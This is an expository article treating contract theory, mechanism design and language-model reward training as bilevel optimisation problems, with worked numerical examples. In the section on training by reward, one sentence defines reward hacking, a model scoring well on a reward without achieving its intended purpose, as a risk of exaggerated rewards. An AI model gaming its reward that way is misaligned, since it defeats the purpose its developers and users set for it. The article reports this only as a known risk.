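# Incentive Design as Bilevel Optimisation: Contracts, Mechanisms and Training Rewards

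## Background: a designer, an agent and one optimisation inside another

In incentive design, one party sets pay, rules or rewards for another, which then responds in its own interest. The standard case is an employer deciding how to pay a worker. The employer wants profit, while the worker wants pay but dislikes effort, and chooses how hard to work after seeing the terms. To compare two pay schemes, the employer has to work out how much effort each would bring, so the employer's optimisation problem contains the worker's. Mathematicians call this a bilevel program, which is an optimisation problem with a constraint requiring some of its variables to solve a second optimisation problem. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. "Designer" is a more general word for whoever sets the incentives.

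Suppose a worker who makes effort y produces goods worth y on average, with daily output varying by luck, and that the effort costs the worker the equivalent of y²/2 in money. The employer pays the worker a share x of the output. The worker's average gain is xy − y²/2, which is highest at y = x, so a worker on a 30 per cent share makes effort 0.3. The employer keeps (1 − x)y on average. Because the worker chooses y = x, this equals (1 − x)x, which is highest at x = 1/2. The employer then earns 1/4 on average and the worker gains 1/8. An effort of 1 would raise their joint gain from 3/8 to 1/2, but the worker would choose it only if paid the whole output, which would leave the employer with nothing.

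### The general program

Write x for the designer's choice and y for the agent's. The bilevel program is then:

> maximise F(x, y) over x and y,
> subject to y ∈ S(x) and G(x, y) ≤ 0,
> where S(x) is the set of all y in Y that maximise f(x, y).

F is the designer's objective and f is the agent's. Y is the set of choices open to the agent, and G represents any other constraints on the designer. The designer chooses x at the upper level, and the agent maximises f for that x at the lower level. S(x) is the agent's solution set, and each of its members is a best response to x. The agent's value function, V(x) = max f(x, y) over y in Y, gives the highest payoff the agent can reach for a given x. In the example, S(x) contains only the effort x, and V(x) = x²/2. Optimisation texts usually minimise at both levels, which changes only the signs.

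The designer's problem is written as a choice of both x and y, with y restricted to S(x). Without that constraint, the employer in the example would choose a share of zero and unlimited effort. The constraint can also be written using the value function, since y is a best response exactly when y lies in Y and f(x, y) ≥ V(x). Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* that this version needs no convexity at the lower level, though V is known only implicitly and may have kinks. The problem remains difficult in either form. Zhu and Boedecker (2026) note in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* that the whole program can be nonconvex and very hard to solve even when every function in it is convex.

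The model also needs a rule for ties, where several actions are equally good for the agent. Suppose the worker can either work (effort 1, cost 1/2) or stay idle. At a share of exactly one half, both options give the worker a payoff of zero, so S(x) contains both. The employer earns 1/2 if the worker works and nothing otherwise. The optimistic convention resolves the tie in the designer's favour, which makes a share of one half optimal. Under the pessimistic convention the tie goes against the designer, who must offer slightly more than one half. No best offer then exists, because the designer could always offer slightly less. For this reason, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) needs stronger assumptions to guarantee a solution in the pessimistic case. Contract theorists nearly always use the optimistic convention. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction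 to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, justify it by noting that a small change in the terms would make the agent strictly prefer the intended action, as raising the share slightly above one half does here.

### Hidden actions and hidden types

A contract is a rule that sets the agent's payment based on what the principal can observe. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a brand that hires a social media influencer can count views and sales but cannot see how much care went into the post. It can pay a flat fee, by the view or by the sale, but it cannot pay for care. This is hidden action, or moral hazard, in which the principal sees an outcome but not the choice that led to it. The brand cannot work out the influencer's care from the outcome, because luck also affects how well a post does.

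Bai and colleagues write the hidden-action problem directly as a bilevel program with two constraints. The list x gives a wage for each of n possible outputs, and the agent's action y determines the probability of each output. The principal maximises the expected utility of output minus wage, and the agent maximises the expected utility of the wage minus the cost of the action.

The incentive-compatibility constraint is the condition y ∈ S(x), which requires the intended action to be a best response. The participation constraint, or individual rationality, requires the agent's payoff from accepting the contract, V(x), to be at least what the agent could get elsewhere. A worker who could earn 1/4 in another job will not take the half share, which is worth only 1/8. To hire this worker, the employer has to raise the share to about 0.71, which lowers profit from 0.25 to about 0.21.

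Many models add limited liability, the rule that payments to the agent cannot be negative. Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, explains that without this rule the principal could sell the business to the agent. In the example, with no outside job, the employer would let the worker keep all the output in return for a fixed fee of 1/2. The worker would make effort 1 and just break even on average, and the employer would collect 1/2, twice the profit from the most profitable output share. But whenever output fell below 1/2, the worker's net pay would be negative, so limited liability rules out this easy solution. Non-negative pay also ensures that the agent is willing to participate, provided the agent can always do nothing at no cost and has no better option elsewhere.

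Sometimes the hidden information is a fact about the agent, which economists call the agent's type. They call the problem hidden type, or adverse selection, when only the agent knows its type and can misreport it. In the basic model of *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), a buyer wants goods from a producer whose cost per unit is either low or high. The buyer offers a menu of quantity and payment pairs, and the producer picks one.

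Suppose a producer's cost is either 1 or 2 per unit, and the buyer wants 10 units from a low-cost producer and 6 from a high-cost one. A buyer who knew the cost would pay 10 for the ten units or 12 for the six, just covering the producer's costs. If the buyer offers both orders at these prices, a low-cost producer takes the smaller one, makes six units for 6 and keeps the other 6 as profit. The menu is not incentive compatible, because the low-cost producer gains by passing for a high-cost one. To prevent this, the buyer must pay at least 16 for the ten units. Incentive compatibility now means that each type of producer prefers the order meant for it, so there is one lower-level problem per type, and the buyer's objective is an average over the types.

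### Training by reward, and a table of correspondences

Training or steering a language model by reward fits the same template. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the provider of a reward model (a function that scores responses) as the designer and the language model as the agent. The agent chooses a policy, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The chosen policy maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy's output distribution from a base model's. The designer wants the policy to maximise the user's expected utility.

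Wang and colleagues give a two-response example in which the designer serves the user better by exaggerating the user's utility than by using it directly as the reward. A base model gives a slanted answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral answer 10 per cent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and a KL penalty of weight 1, the neutral answer rises only to 23 per cent, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 per cent, and expected utility to 1.69. The penalty holds the policy near the base model, so a designer who anticipates the policy's response exaggerates the difference between the rewards. In practice, exaggeration has a limit, because large rewards pull the policy far from the base model and encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well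 on the reward without achieving its intended purpose.

| Problem | x, set by the designer | y, chosen by the agent | F, the designer's objective | f, the agent's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden action | A payment for each observable outcome | An action, such as effort | Expected value of the outcome minus expected payment | Expected utility of the payment minus the cost of the action |
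| Hidden type | A menu of quantities and payments | An item from the menu, for each type | Value of the goods minus payment, averaged over types | Payment minus the cost of production, given the true type |
| Training by reward | A reward model | A policy | The user's expected utility | Expected reward minus a KL penalty |

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes correspondences that hold by definition, correspondences that need a theorem, and formal similarities that fail under specific conditions. The two economic problems are bilevel programs by definition. So is reward design as Wang and colleagues formulate it, because they define the policy as the exact maximiser of f. A real training run only approximates that maximiser, and how closely it does so is an empirical question.

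Machine learning has other bilevel programs that involve no conflict. In hyperparameter tuning, the upper level picks settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers to minimise error on validation data, and the lower level fits the model to the training data under those settings. In meta-learning, the upper level picks, for example, a starting point from which a model will learn new tasks quickly, and the lower level does the learning. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) lists both alongside bilevel reinforcement learning, where the upper level sets the parameters of a reward and the lower level learns a policy under it. These problems share their mathematics with incentive design, and many solution methods carry over. But in tuning, the designer writes the training loss, can replace it if it works badly, and can inspect everything the lower level produces, whereas an employer must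 take a worker's dislike of effort as given. Laffont and Martimort name conflicting objectives and dispersed information as the two ingredients of incentive theory, and hyperparameter tuning has neither in the sense they intend. Training by reward doesn't fit neatly with either tuning or employment, since the designer writes the reward there too.

### Order and commitment

In the bilevel program, the designer moves first, anticipating the agent's response, and the agent sees the move and believes it will stand. In the worker example, an employer who sets the share only after the work is done has no reason to pay anything, because any pay would only reduce profit. A worker who expects this makes no effort, and both end up with nothing. The employer can also go wrong by failing to anticipate the worker's response. At a share of 1/4, the worker's effort is 1/4, and an employer who treated that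 effort as fixed would cut the share to save money. Once the employer accounts for the extra effort that a higher share brings, profit rises with the share up to one half.

Laffont and Martimort secure commitment by assuming a benevolent court that enforces the contract and punishes deviations. They concede in a footnote that this assumption is less innocuous than it looks. It looks innocuous because no one pays a penalty in equilibrium, but judges need incentives of their own. They suggest that judges want to keep a good reputation, then admit that the same argument might explain how the principal and agent could reach an efficient outcome without any of the theory.

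Commitment can fail in two ways, both of which can happen with the producer whose costs are hidden. First, the buyer may renege. Once a producer picks the ten-unit order for 16, the buyer knows that each unit costs 1 to make and would like to pay only 10. A producer who expects this will not reveal the cost. Second, both sides may agree to renegotiate. Suppose the buyer shrinks the smaller order from six units for 12 to four for 8, so that a low-cost producer gains only 4 by pretending to have high costs. Once a high-cost producer has picked that order, both sides can gain by going back up to six units, provided the buyer values the extra units at more than they cost to make. A low-cost producer who expects this revision will pretend after all, so renegotiation can undo the original incentives even though it benefits both sides when it happens.

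In model training, which side moves first is a modelling choice. Wang and colleagues let the reward move first, and so does *PARL* (2023), a framework for aligning policies with human feedback, which writes the policy's parameters as a function of the designer's reward parameters. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) reverses the order. It studies repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers retrain the reward model on data produced by the current policy. If the reward model nearly converges between policy updates, the policy is in effect the leader and the reward model the follower. The equations look similar in both cases, but what matters in the second is whether the policy update accounts for the reward model's response, rather than the reverse.

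### Where the two literatures began

Optimisation researchers trace bilevel programs to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 book on market structure, *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*. In his model, one firm fixes its output and a rival then responds. After that response, the first firm would prefer to cut its own output, but its advantage depends on being unable to do so. Such problems are still called Stackelberg games, with a leader and a follower. Zhu and Boedecker credit Bracken and McGill with formulating them, in 1973, as mathematical programs that have an optimisation problem among their constraints.

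Economists came to this structure by studying delegation. In 1776, Adam Smith described something very like hidden action when he reported French landowners' complaints that sharecroppers used the master's cattle for carting, where the sharecropper kept all the profit, instead of for ploughing, where the two split it. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973), from the same year as Bracken and McGill, defined the relation between principal and agent in general terms as one party acting for another in some domain of decisions. The central paper on hidden action, *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), dates from 1975 but was published much later. It showed, among other things, that replacing the agent's maximisation with its first-order condition, the requirement that marginal payoff be zero, can miss the solution. Bai and colleagues built their 2026 method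 for bilevel programs around the counterexample in that paper.

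## Hidden action with finitely many choices: the inner problem as a list of inequalities

Hidden-action problems are easiest to solve when the agent has few actions to choose from. Dütting and colleagues use an example with three actions and three outcomes, where the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. Action 1 amounts to doing nothing, action 2 takes some effort, and action 3 takes more.

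| Action | Chance of outcome 1 (worth 0) | Chance of outcome 2 (worth 1) | Chance of outcome 3 (worth 7) | Cost to the agent | Expected value to the principal | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A principal who could see the action would pay 2 for action 3, just covering its cost, and keep 4. But the principal sees only the outcome, and either costly action can lead to outcome 2 or outcome 3. A contract is therefore a list of three payments (t₁, t₂, t₃), one per outcome. Limited liability means that no payment can be negative. Both sides are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they end up with.

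### One inequality for each alternative

Write qᵢⱼ for the probability of outcome j under action i, and cᵢ for the action's cost. Under the contract t, the agent's expected gain from action i is

> U(i) = qᵢ₁t₁ + qᵢ₂t₂ + … + qᵢₘtₘ − cᵢ.

Action i is a best response exactly when no other action gives the agent more:

> U(i) ≥ U(k) for every other action k.

With n actions, this is a list of n − 1 inequalities, and together they replace the agent's maximisation. Each one is linear in the payments, because the probabilities and costs are given numbers. To induce action 3 in the example, the principal needs

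> t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₁ (action 3 is at least as good as action 1),
> t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1 (action 3 is at least as good as action 2).

The second inequality simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3. Moving from action 2 to action 3 costs the agent 1 and shifts a probability of only 1/3 from outcome 2 to outcome 3, so the payment for outcome 3 must exceed the payment for outcome 2 by at least 3. Action 1 costs the agent nothing, so the participation constraint holds automatically.

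### The cheapest contract for each action

These inequalities apply to one intended action, and the principal doesn't know in advance which action to aim for. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, therefore first find the cheapest contract that makes each action a best response. They then compare the actions and choose the one with the largest difference between expected value and expected payment. They offered this procedure as an alternative to the first-order condition, which Mirrlees had shown to be unreliable.

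With a risk-neutral agent, the first step is a linear program, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

> minimise qᵢ₁t₁ + … + qᵢₘtₘ over t,
> subject to U(i) ≥ U(k) for every k ≠ i, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

Computers solve such programs quickly even with many variables, and the example is small enough to solve by hand. In all three cases the principal pays nothing for outcome 1, which occurs only if the agent does nothing.

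For action 1, the cheapest contract pays nothing. For action 2, the expected payment t₂/2 + t₃/2 must be at least 1 to cover the agent's cost. The contracts (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) all achieve this minimum. For action 3, the condition t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3 means that the expected payment t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 is at least t₂ + 2.5. Its minimum is 2.5, at t₂ = 0 and t₃ = 3. This exceeds the agent's cost of 2, so the agent also prefers action 3 to doing nothing.

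| Action to induce | A cheapest contract | Expected payment | Agent's gain | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The principal's best contract is therefore (0, 0, 3). The principal gets 3.5, compared with 4 when actions are visible, and the other 0.5 goes to the agent as what economists call a rent. The principal can't take it back by cutting t₃, because the agent would then switch to action 2.

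The first step is harder when the agent dislikes risk, because the constraints then contain the utility of each payment, u(tⱼ), which is not linear in the payment. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) describes Grossman and Hart's solution, in which the principal chooses the utilities uⱼ = u(tⱼ) instead of the payments, so the constraints are linear again. The payment needed to provide a given utility is a convex function of that utility, because each extra unit of utility takes more money than the last. The first step is then a convex program with linear constraints, which is still tractable. This approach requires the agent's utility to separate into a part for money and a part for effort.

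### Why the payment falls on one outcome

To see why the best contract pays only for outcome 3, compare the cost of a payment with the incentive it creates. If the agent takes action 3, a payment of 1 for outcome j costs the principal q₃ⱼ on average. It raises the agent's gain from action 3, relative to action 2, by q₃ⱼ − q₂ⱼ. The incentive per unit of expected cost is

> (q₃ⱼ − q₂ⱼ)/q₃ⱼ = 1 − q₂ⱼ/q₃ⱼ.

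The incentive per unit of expected payment increases with the likelihood ratio q₃ⱼ/q₂ⱼ, which measures how strongly outcome j indicates action 3 rather than action 2. For outcome 3 the ratio is 5/3, so each unit of expected payment provides 0.4 units of incentive. For outcome 2 the ratio is 1/3 and the incentive is −2 per unit, so a payment there encourages the agent to choose action 2. The agent needs an incentive of 1 to bear the extra cost of action 3, so the expected payment is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

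The value of an outcome to the principal affects which action the principal wants, but it does not appear in this calculation. The payments depend only on what the outcomes reveal about the agent's choice. In an example from Stole, low, middling and high output have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. Middling output is the strongest sign of low effort, so a risk-averse agent should earn less for it than for low output.

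With more actions, several inequalities may hold with equality at once, and the principal may need to pay for more than one outcome. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) proves that n − 1 positive payments are always enough when there are n actions. Even so, the best contract can pay less for a more valuable outcome. In one of the paper's examples, with four actions and six outcomes, it pays about 3.93 for an outcome worth 5, 2.04 for one worth 5.1 and nothing for one worth 5.2. The last outcome occurs only under the most expensive action, which costs the agent 0.2 more than the intended one but brings the principal only 0.1 more. Any payment for that outcome would draw the agent towards that action. A salesperson on such a contract would have reason to hide or cancel orders.

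### Actions that no contract can induce

For some actions the linear program has no solution. Suppose the agent in the three-action example also has a fourth action, which costs 1.6 and leads to outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 2/3. An agent who chose between actions 2 and 3 by a fair coin toss would produce the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. Under any contract, the coin toss brings the same expected payment as the fourth action and costs 0.1 less. At least one of actions 2 and 3 must therefore be better for the agent than the fourth action, so no contract can induce the fourth action.

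Dütting and colleagues credit the general result to Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, a paper about renegotiation. A contract can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions gives the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. The coin-toss argument proves that such a mixture makes an action impossible to induce. The converse follows from duality, the theory that pairs each linear program with a second one, called its dual. The dual has one variable for each constraint of the original program, apart from the requirements that payments not be negative. For action i it assigns a weight λₖ to each alternative action k:

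> maximise the sum over k of λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ),
> subject to: the sum over k of λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) is at most qᵢⱼ for every outcome j, and λₖ ≥ 0.

When the original program has a solution, the two programs have the same optimal value. For action 3 in the original example, the best weights are λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 2.5, which give a value of 2.5, equal to the expected payment. Each weight measures how fast the expected payment rises as the corresponding inequality is tightened. The weight on action 1 is zero because the agent strictly prefers action 3 to doing nothing. The weight of 2.5 on action 2 means that if action 3 cost the agent 0.1 more, the principal would have to pay 0.25 more on average.

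When no contract can induce the action, the dual's value has no upper limit. For the fourth action, a weight of K/2 on each of actions 2 and 3 makes the sums in the constraints zero for every outcome, because the coin toss between them reproduces the fourth action's probabilities. The constraints therefore hold however large K is, while the objective equals 0.1K and so can be made as large as we like.

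The converse also holds. If the dual is unbounded, the weights can grow in some fixed proportions that raise the objective without making any constraint sum positive. Each action's probabilities add up to one, so the constraint sums add up to zero across outcomes. Since none is positive, all must be zero. Dividing the weights by their total then gives a mixture of actions with the same outcome probabilities as action i and a lower average cost.

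An action that fails this test never has the largest joint gain, because the cheaper mixture has the same expected value and so includes at least one action with a larger joint gain. The principal can always induce the action with the largest joint gain, if necessary by giving the agent the whole output. Failures are rare when outcomes have many independent parts, such as the separate sales of several products. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) explains that a mixture of such distributions rarely has independent parts, so it can rarely match another action's distribution exactly.

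### Paying a fixed share

In practice, many contracts are linear, meaning that they pay the agent a fixed share of the output. With a share α in the three-action example, the agent's gain is 0 from action 1, 4α − 1 from action 2 and 6α − 2 from action 3. The agent does nothing until the share reaches 1/4, then takes action 2 until it reaches 1/2, and takes action 3 from there on. The principal should offer the lowest share that induces the intended action. A share of 1/4 leaves the principal with 3/4 × 4 = 3, and a share of 1/2 leaves 1/2 × 6 = 3, so the best linear contract earns the principal 3, compared with 3.5 under the contract (0, 0, 3).

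The half share pays 0.5 for outcome 2 and 3.5 for outcome 3. Outcome 2 is evidence of action 2, so paying for it weakens the incentive to take action 3, and the principal has to add 0.5 to the payment for outcome 3 to compensate.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives a general bound on this loss. With n actions, the best contract earns the principal at most n times as much as the best linear contract. The proof follows the agent's choices as the share rises from 0 to 1. Each time the agent switches to a more valuable action, the agent is indifferent between the old and new actions at the switching share. The principal therefore receives the whole increase in joint gain at that share, so the increase can't exceed the principal's profit there. At most n such increases add up to the largest possible joint gain, which is therefore at most n times the best linear profit. The bound follows because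 no contract can earn the principal more than this joint gain.

The loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Take three actions that lead with certainty to outcomes worth 1, 10 and 100, at costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The principal can pay 97.2 for the best outcome and nothing for the others, and keep 2.8. A linear contract must give the agent 90 per cent of the output to induce the second action and 99 per cent to induce the third. In both cases the principal keeps 1, the same profit as from paying nothing. The principal can infer the action from the outcome, so the loss comes entirely from the linear form of the contract. With larger gaps between the outcomes, the ratio of the two profits, here 2.8, approaches 3, and in similar examples with n actions it approaches n.

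If the highest expected value is at most H times the lowest, the worst-case ratio grows only in proportion to the logarithm of H, and the same holds for the spread of costs. Linear contracts therefore do very badly only when there are many actions with a very wide range of both values and costs. Requiring only that a contract never pay less for a better outcome doesn't avoid the problem, because the best contract overall can still earn n − 1 times as much as the best one that meets this requirement. Linear contracts also give the best worst-case guarantee under some kinds of uncertainty about the agent's actions, which helps to explain their popularity.

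### Ties, and when no best contract exists

At (0, 0, 3) the agent gains 0.5 from either action 2 or action 3. The principal gets 3.5 if the agent takes action 3, but only 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 if the agent takes action 2. The cheapest contract normally produces ties like this, because if the agent strictly preferred the intended action to every alternative, the principal could cut one of the payments slightly without changing the agent's choice.

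In symbols, the optimistic and pessimistic conventions give two different bilevel problems:

The optimistic problem is to choose x to maximise the highest value of F(x, y) over y in S(x), and the pessimistic problem is to choose x to maximise the lowest value over the same set.

In the terminology of *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the agent is collaborative in the first problem and adversarial in the second. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) adopts the optimistic convention by defining a contract as a list of payments together with a recommended action.

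In the example, the contract (0, 0, 3) solves the optimistic problem and is worth 3.5. In the pessimistic problem, the same contract is worth only 2.5, and no best contract exists, as in the earlier example of the worker who can work or stay idle. A last payment of 3.03 leaves the principal 3.475 and one of 3.003 leaves 3.4975, but no last payment leaves 3.5.

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, give conditions that explain the difference. Suppose that both objectives are continuous and that the agent's choice set is compact, meaning closed and bounded. As the designer's choice approaches a tie, the optimistic value may jump up at the tie itself, but it can't drop there. A function with this property, called upper semicontinuity, always reaches a maximum on a compact set. The pessimistic value can drop at a tie, just as it does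 at (0, 0, 3), so its maximum may be missing. (Bolte and colleagues minimise, so their directions are reversed.)

The designer's choices need to be bounded too. Stole describes a result by Mirrlees for a risk-averse agent with normally distributed output. With unlimited punishments, the principal can come arbitrarily close to the profit available when effort is visible, by threatening ever harsher punishments for ever rarer low outputs. No contract reaches that profit, so even the optimistic problem has no solution. Limited liability prevents such punishments.

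With finitely many actions and risk-neutral parties, the principal can break any tie by giving the agent a small fraction ε of the principal's net profit. The payment for outcome j, which is worth rⱼ to the principal, changes from tⱼ to tⱼ + ε(rⱼ − tⱼ). Among the tied actions, the agent then prefers the one that is most profitable for the principal. If ε is small enough, the agent also still prefers it to every action outside the tie, and the principal gives up only a fraction ε of the profit. The pessimistic principal can therefore get arbitrarily close to the optimistic optimum.

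Other bilevel programs may offer the designer no such remedy. Suppose an agent is indifferent among all y from 0 to 1, whatever the designer does, and the designer's payoff is y. The optimistic value is then 1 and the pessimistic value is 0. Pujara and Sinha explain that the pessimistic problem in general effectively has three levels, because finding the worst of the agent's best responses is itself an optimisation problem.

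Ties also make the best contract fragile. If action 3 costs the agent 2.05 instead of 2, the contract (0, 0, 3) leads to action 2, and the principal loses 1. An agent who only roughly maximises might also switch to action 2.

### Why bilevel programs are usually much harder

The Grossman–Hart method solves one linear program per action, so the work grows modestly with the number of actions and outcomes. Most bilevel programs have no comparably fast method. Bilevel programming is NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, so a fast general method for the linear case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

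Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable*, prove that linear bilevel programs stay NP-hard even when the leader chooses only one number between 0 and 1, so this difficulty does not come from the size of the designer's problem. In their proof, the follower's optimal response gives the digits of that number in base 3, which lets a single number encode a long list of true-or-false choices.

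Bilevel programs with polynomial objectives are harder still. Bolte and colleagues prove that they are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even for polynomials of degree at most five and a follower whose variables each lie between 0 and 1. Solving a problem in the class NP means deciding whether some solution passes a quick check, while for problems in Σ₂ᵖ it can mean deciding whether some choice succeeds against every possible reply. An example is deciding whether a given range contains a whole number that no selection of numbers from a given list adds up to. Checking a proposed number requires ruling out every selection. Bolte and colleagues turn this problem into a bilevel program in which the leader picks the number, the follower looks for the selection whose sum is closest to it, and the leader gains only if no selection matches it exactly. Complexity theorists generally believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ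 are harder than anything in NP.

The contract problem is easy because the agent's actions form a short, explicit list. The contracts that make a given action a best response form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the principal's profit is linear within it, so the principal has only n linear programs to solve, one per action. Sugishita and Carvalho show that the feasible set of a linear bilevel program is also a union of polyhedra, but the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of constraints on the follower. If the agent has 50 possible actions, the principal solves 50 linear programs, whereas a follower with 50 constraints could produce as many as 2⁵⁰ regions, about a thousand trillion.

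Contract problems become hard in the same way when the agent has too many options to list. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* gives the example of a principal choosing which of n workers to motivate on a joint project, with 2ⁿ possible teams. Even if each worker adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, finding the best contract is NP-hard, though fast methods can get as close to the optimum as desired.

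*Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) studies an agent who takes several actions in sequence. When the actions' results are correlated, getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard, even if the only outcomes are success and failure and the principal has just one payment to set. If the results are independent, a fast algorithm finds the best linear contract, so a long list of options doesn't always make a problem hard. An agent who can choose any level of effort between 0 and 1 has infinitely many alternatives, and the principal would need an inequality for each.

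## Continuous actions: when a first-order condition can stand in for the agent's choice

With continuous effort, the principal faces infinitely many inequalities, U(y) ≥ U(ŷ) for every alternative ŷ, where U(y) is the agent's expected gain from effort y under a given contract. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, also point out that the pairs of contract and action that satisfy all these inequalities may not form a convex set, so the principal can't rely on methods for convex programs.

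The worker paid by a share of output also had a continuum of choices, but one equation was enough because the worker's gain, xy − y²/2, has a single peak, where its slope x − y is zero. The first-order approach treats every problem this way, replacing the whole list of inequalities with the condition that the agent's marginal payoff, U′(y), is zero. At the lowest or highest possible effort, it requires only that the agent would not gain by moving inwards.

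Every best response meets the first-order condition, but so may a local minimum or a local maximum that isn't global. The first-order approach therefore lets the principal choose from a larger set of contract-action pairs, and economists call this the relaxed problem. If the best pair in the relaxed problem also satisfies all the original inequalities, it solves the original problem, and the approach is valid. If not, the principal ends up with a contract designed for an action that the agent won't take.

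### Holmstrom's payment condition

The attraction of the approach is that it gives a formula for the optimal payment. Suppose that output z has probability density q(z, y) when effort is y. A risk-neutral principal pays t(z), and a risk-averse agent gets utility u(t(z)) − c(y). Write q′ for the derivative of the density with respect to effort, and Ū for the utility of the agent's outside option. The relaxed problem is then:

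> maximise ∫ (z − t(z)) q(z, y) dz over t and y,
> subject to ∫ u(t(z)) q(z, y) dz − c(y) ≥ Ū,
> and ∫ u(t(z)) q′(z, y) dz = c′(y).

The second line is the participation constraint, with multiplier λ, and the third is the agent's first-order condition, with multiplier μ. Now consider a small increase in the payment for one particular output z. Per unit of money, it costs the principal q. It also raises the agent's expected utility by u′q, which is worth λu′q to the principal, and changes the agent's marginal payoff by u′q′, which is worth μu′q′. At the optimum these effects cancel, so −q + λu′q + μu′q′ = 0. Dividing by u′q gives

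> 1/u′(t(z)) = λ + μ q′(z, y)/q(z, y).

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) derives this condition by a method due to Mirrlees. If the principal is also risk averse, the principal's marginal utility replaces the 1 on the left.

The left side is the money needed to give the agent one more unit of utility, and it rises with the payment. If μ were zero, the payment would be the same for every output, and the agent would have no reason to work. The ratio q′/q, which statisticians call the score, is positive for outputs that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. It plays the same role as 1 − q₂ⱼ/q₃ⱼ in the three-action example, except that the alternative action is now a slightly lower effort. When μ is positive, the agent earns more for outputs that are better evidence of effort. By the same logic, a contract should use any additional signal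 that changes the score.

Stole gives a short argument, due to Ian Jewitt, that μ cannot be negative. The probabilities add up to one at every effort, so the score averages zero and the average of 1/u′ is λ. Multiplying the payment condition by u(t(z)) and averaging shows that the covariance between u and 1/u′ equals μc′(y). This covariance cannot be negative because both u and 1/u′ rise with the payment. Since c′(y) is positive, μ cannot be negative either.

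Holmstrom's worked example is a repairman whose effort y determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The running time z, which is also its value to the principal, has an exponential distribution with mean y. The repairman's utility from pay is 2√t and effort costs y². In this case 1/u′ is √t and the score is (z − y)/y², so the condition becomes

> √t(z) = λ + μ(z − y)/y².

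The repairman's first-order condition gives μ = y³, and the principal's choice of effort gives 4y³ + 2λy = 1. With λ = 1/2, the effort is 1/2 and the payment is (1/4 + z/2)². The repairman earns 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time and 25/16 if it runs four times as long. The utility of this pay is 1/2 + z, so the repairman's expected gain from effort ŷ is 1/2 + ŷ − ŷ². This has a single peak at ŷ = 1/2, so the first-order approach is valid here.

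The repairman's expected gain is 3/4 and the principal's profit is about 0.19. A principal who could observe the effort and had to leave the repairman equally well off would pay a flat wage of about 0.44 for an effort of 0.76 and earn 0.32.

Holmstrom could check validity in this example but not in general. He says in a footnote that the derivation assumes the agent has a unique best action under the optimal contract, and adds that "regrettably we have to leave the question about its validity open".

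### Mirrlees's counterexample

Mirrlees had already constructed a problem in which the approach fails. The designer picks a number x and wants x to be near 2 and the agent's choice y to be near 1:

> The designer minimises (x − 2)² + (y − 1)².
> The agent maximises x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²) over y.

The agent's payoff has two peaks, one near y = −1 of height about x and one near y = 1 of height about 1. The agent picks the higher peak, so y is near 1 when x is below 1 and near −1 when x is above 1. At x = 1, the agent is indifferent between y = −0.957 and y = 0.957. The designer can therefore get y near 1 only if x is at most 1. Under the optimistic convention, the best choice is x = 1 with y = 0.957, and the designer's loss is about 1.00. If the agent chose y = −0.957 instead, the loss would be 4.83.

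Setting the agent's marginal payoff to zero gives the curve

> x = exp(4y)(1 − y)/(1 + y).

For any x between about 0.34 and 2.90, three values of y lie on this curve: the two peaks and the valley between them. The relaxed problem lets the designer choose any of the three. Moving along the curve from the true optimum, the designer can raise x by 0.01 while y falls by only 0.0005, which cuts the apparent loss by 0.02. The true optimum is therefore not a stationary point of the relaxed problem, so a solver started there would move away.

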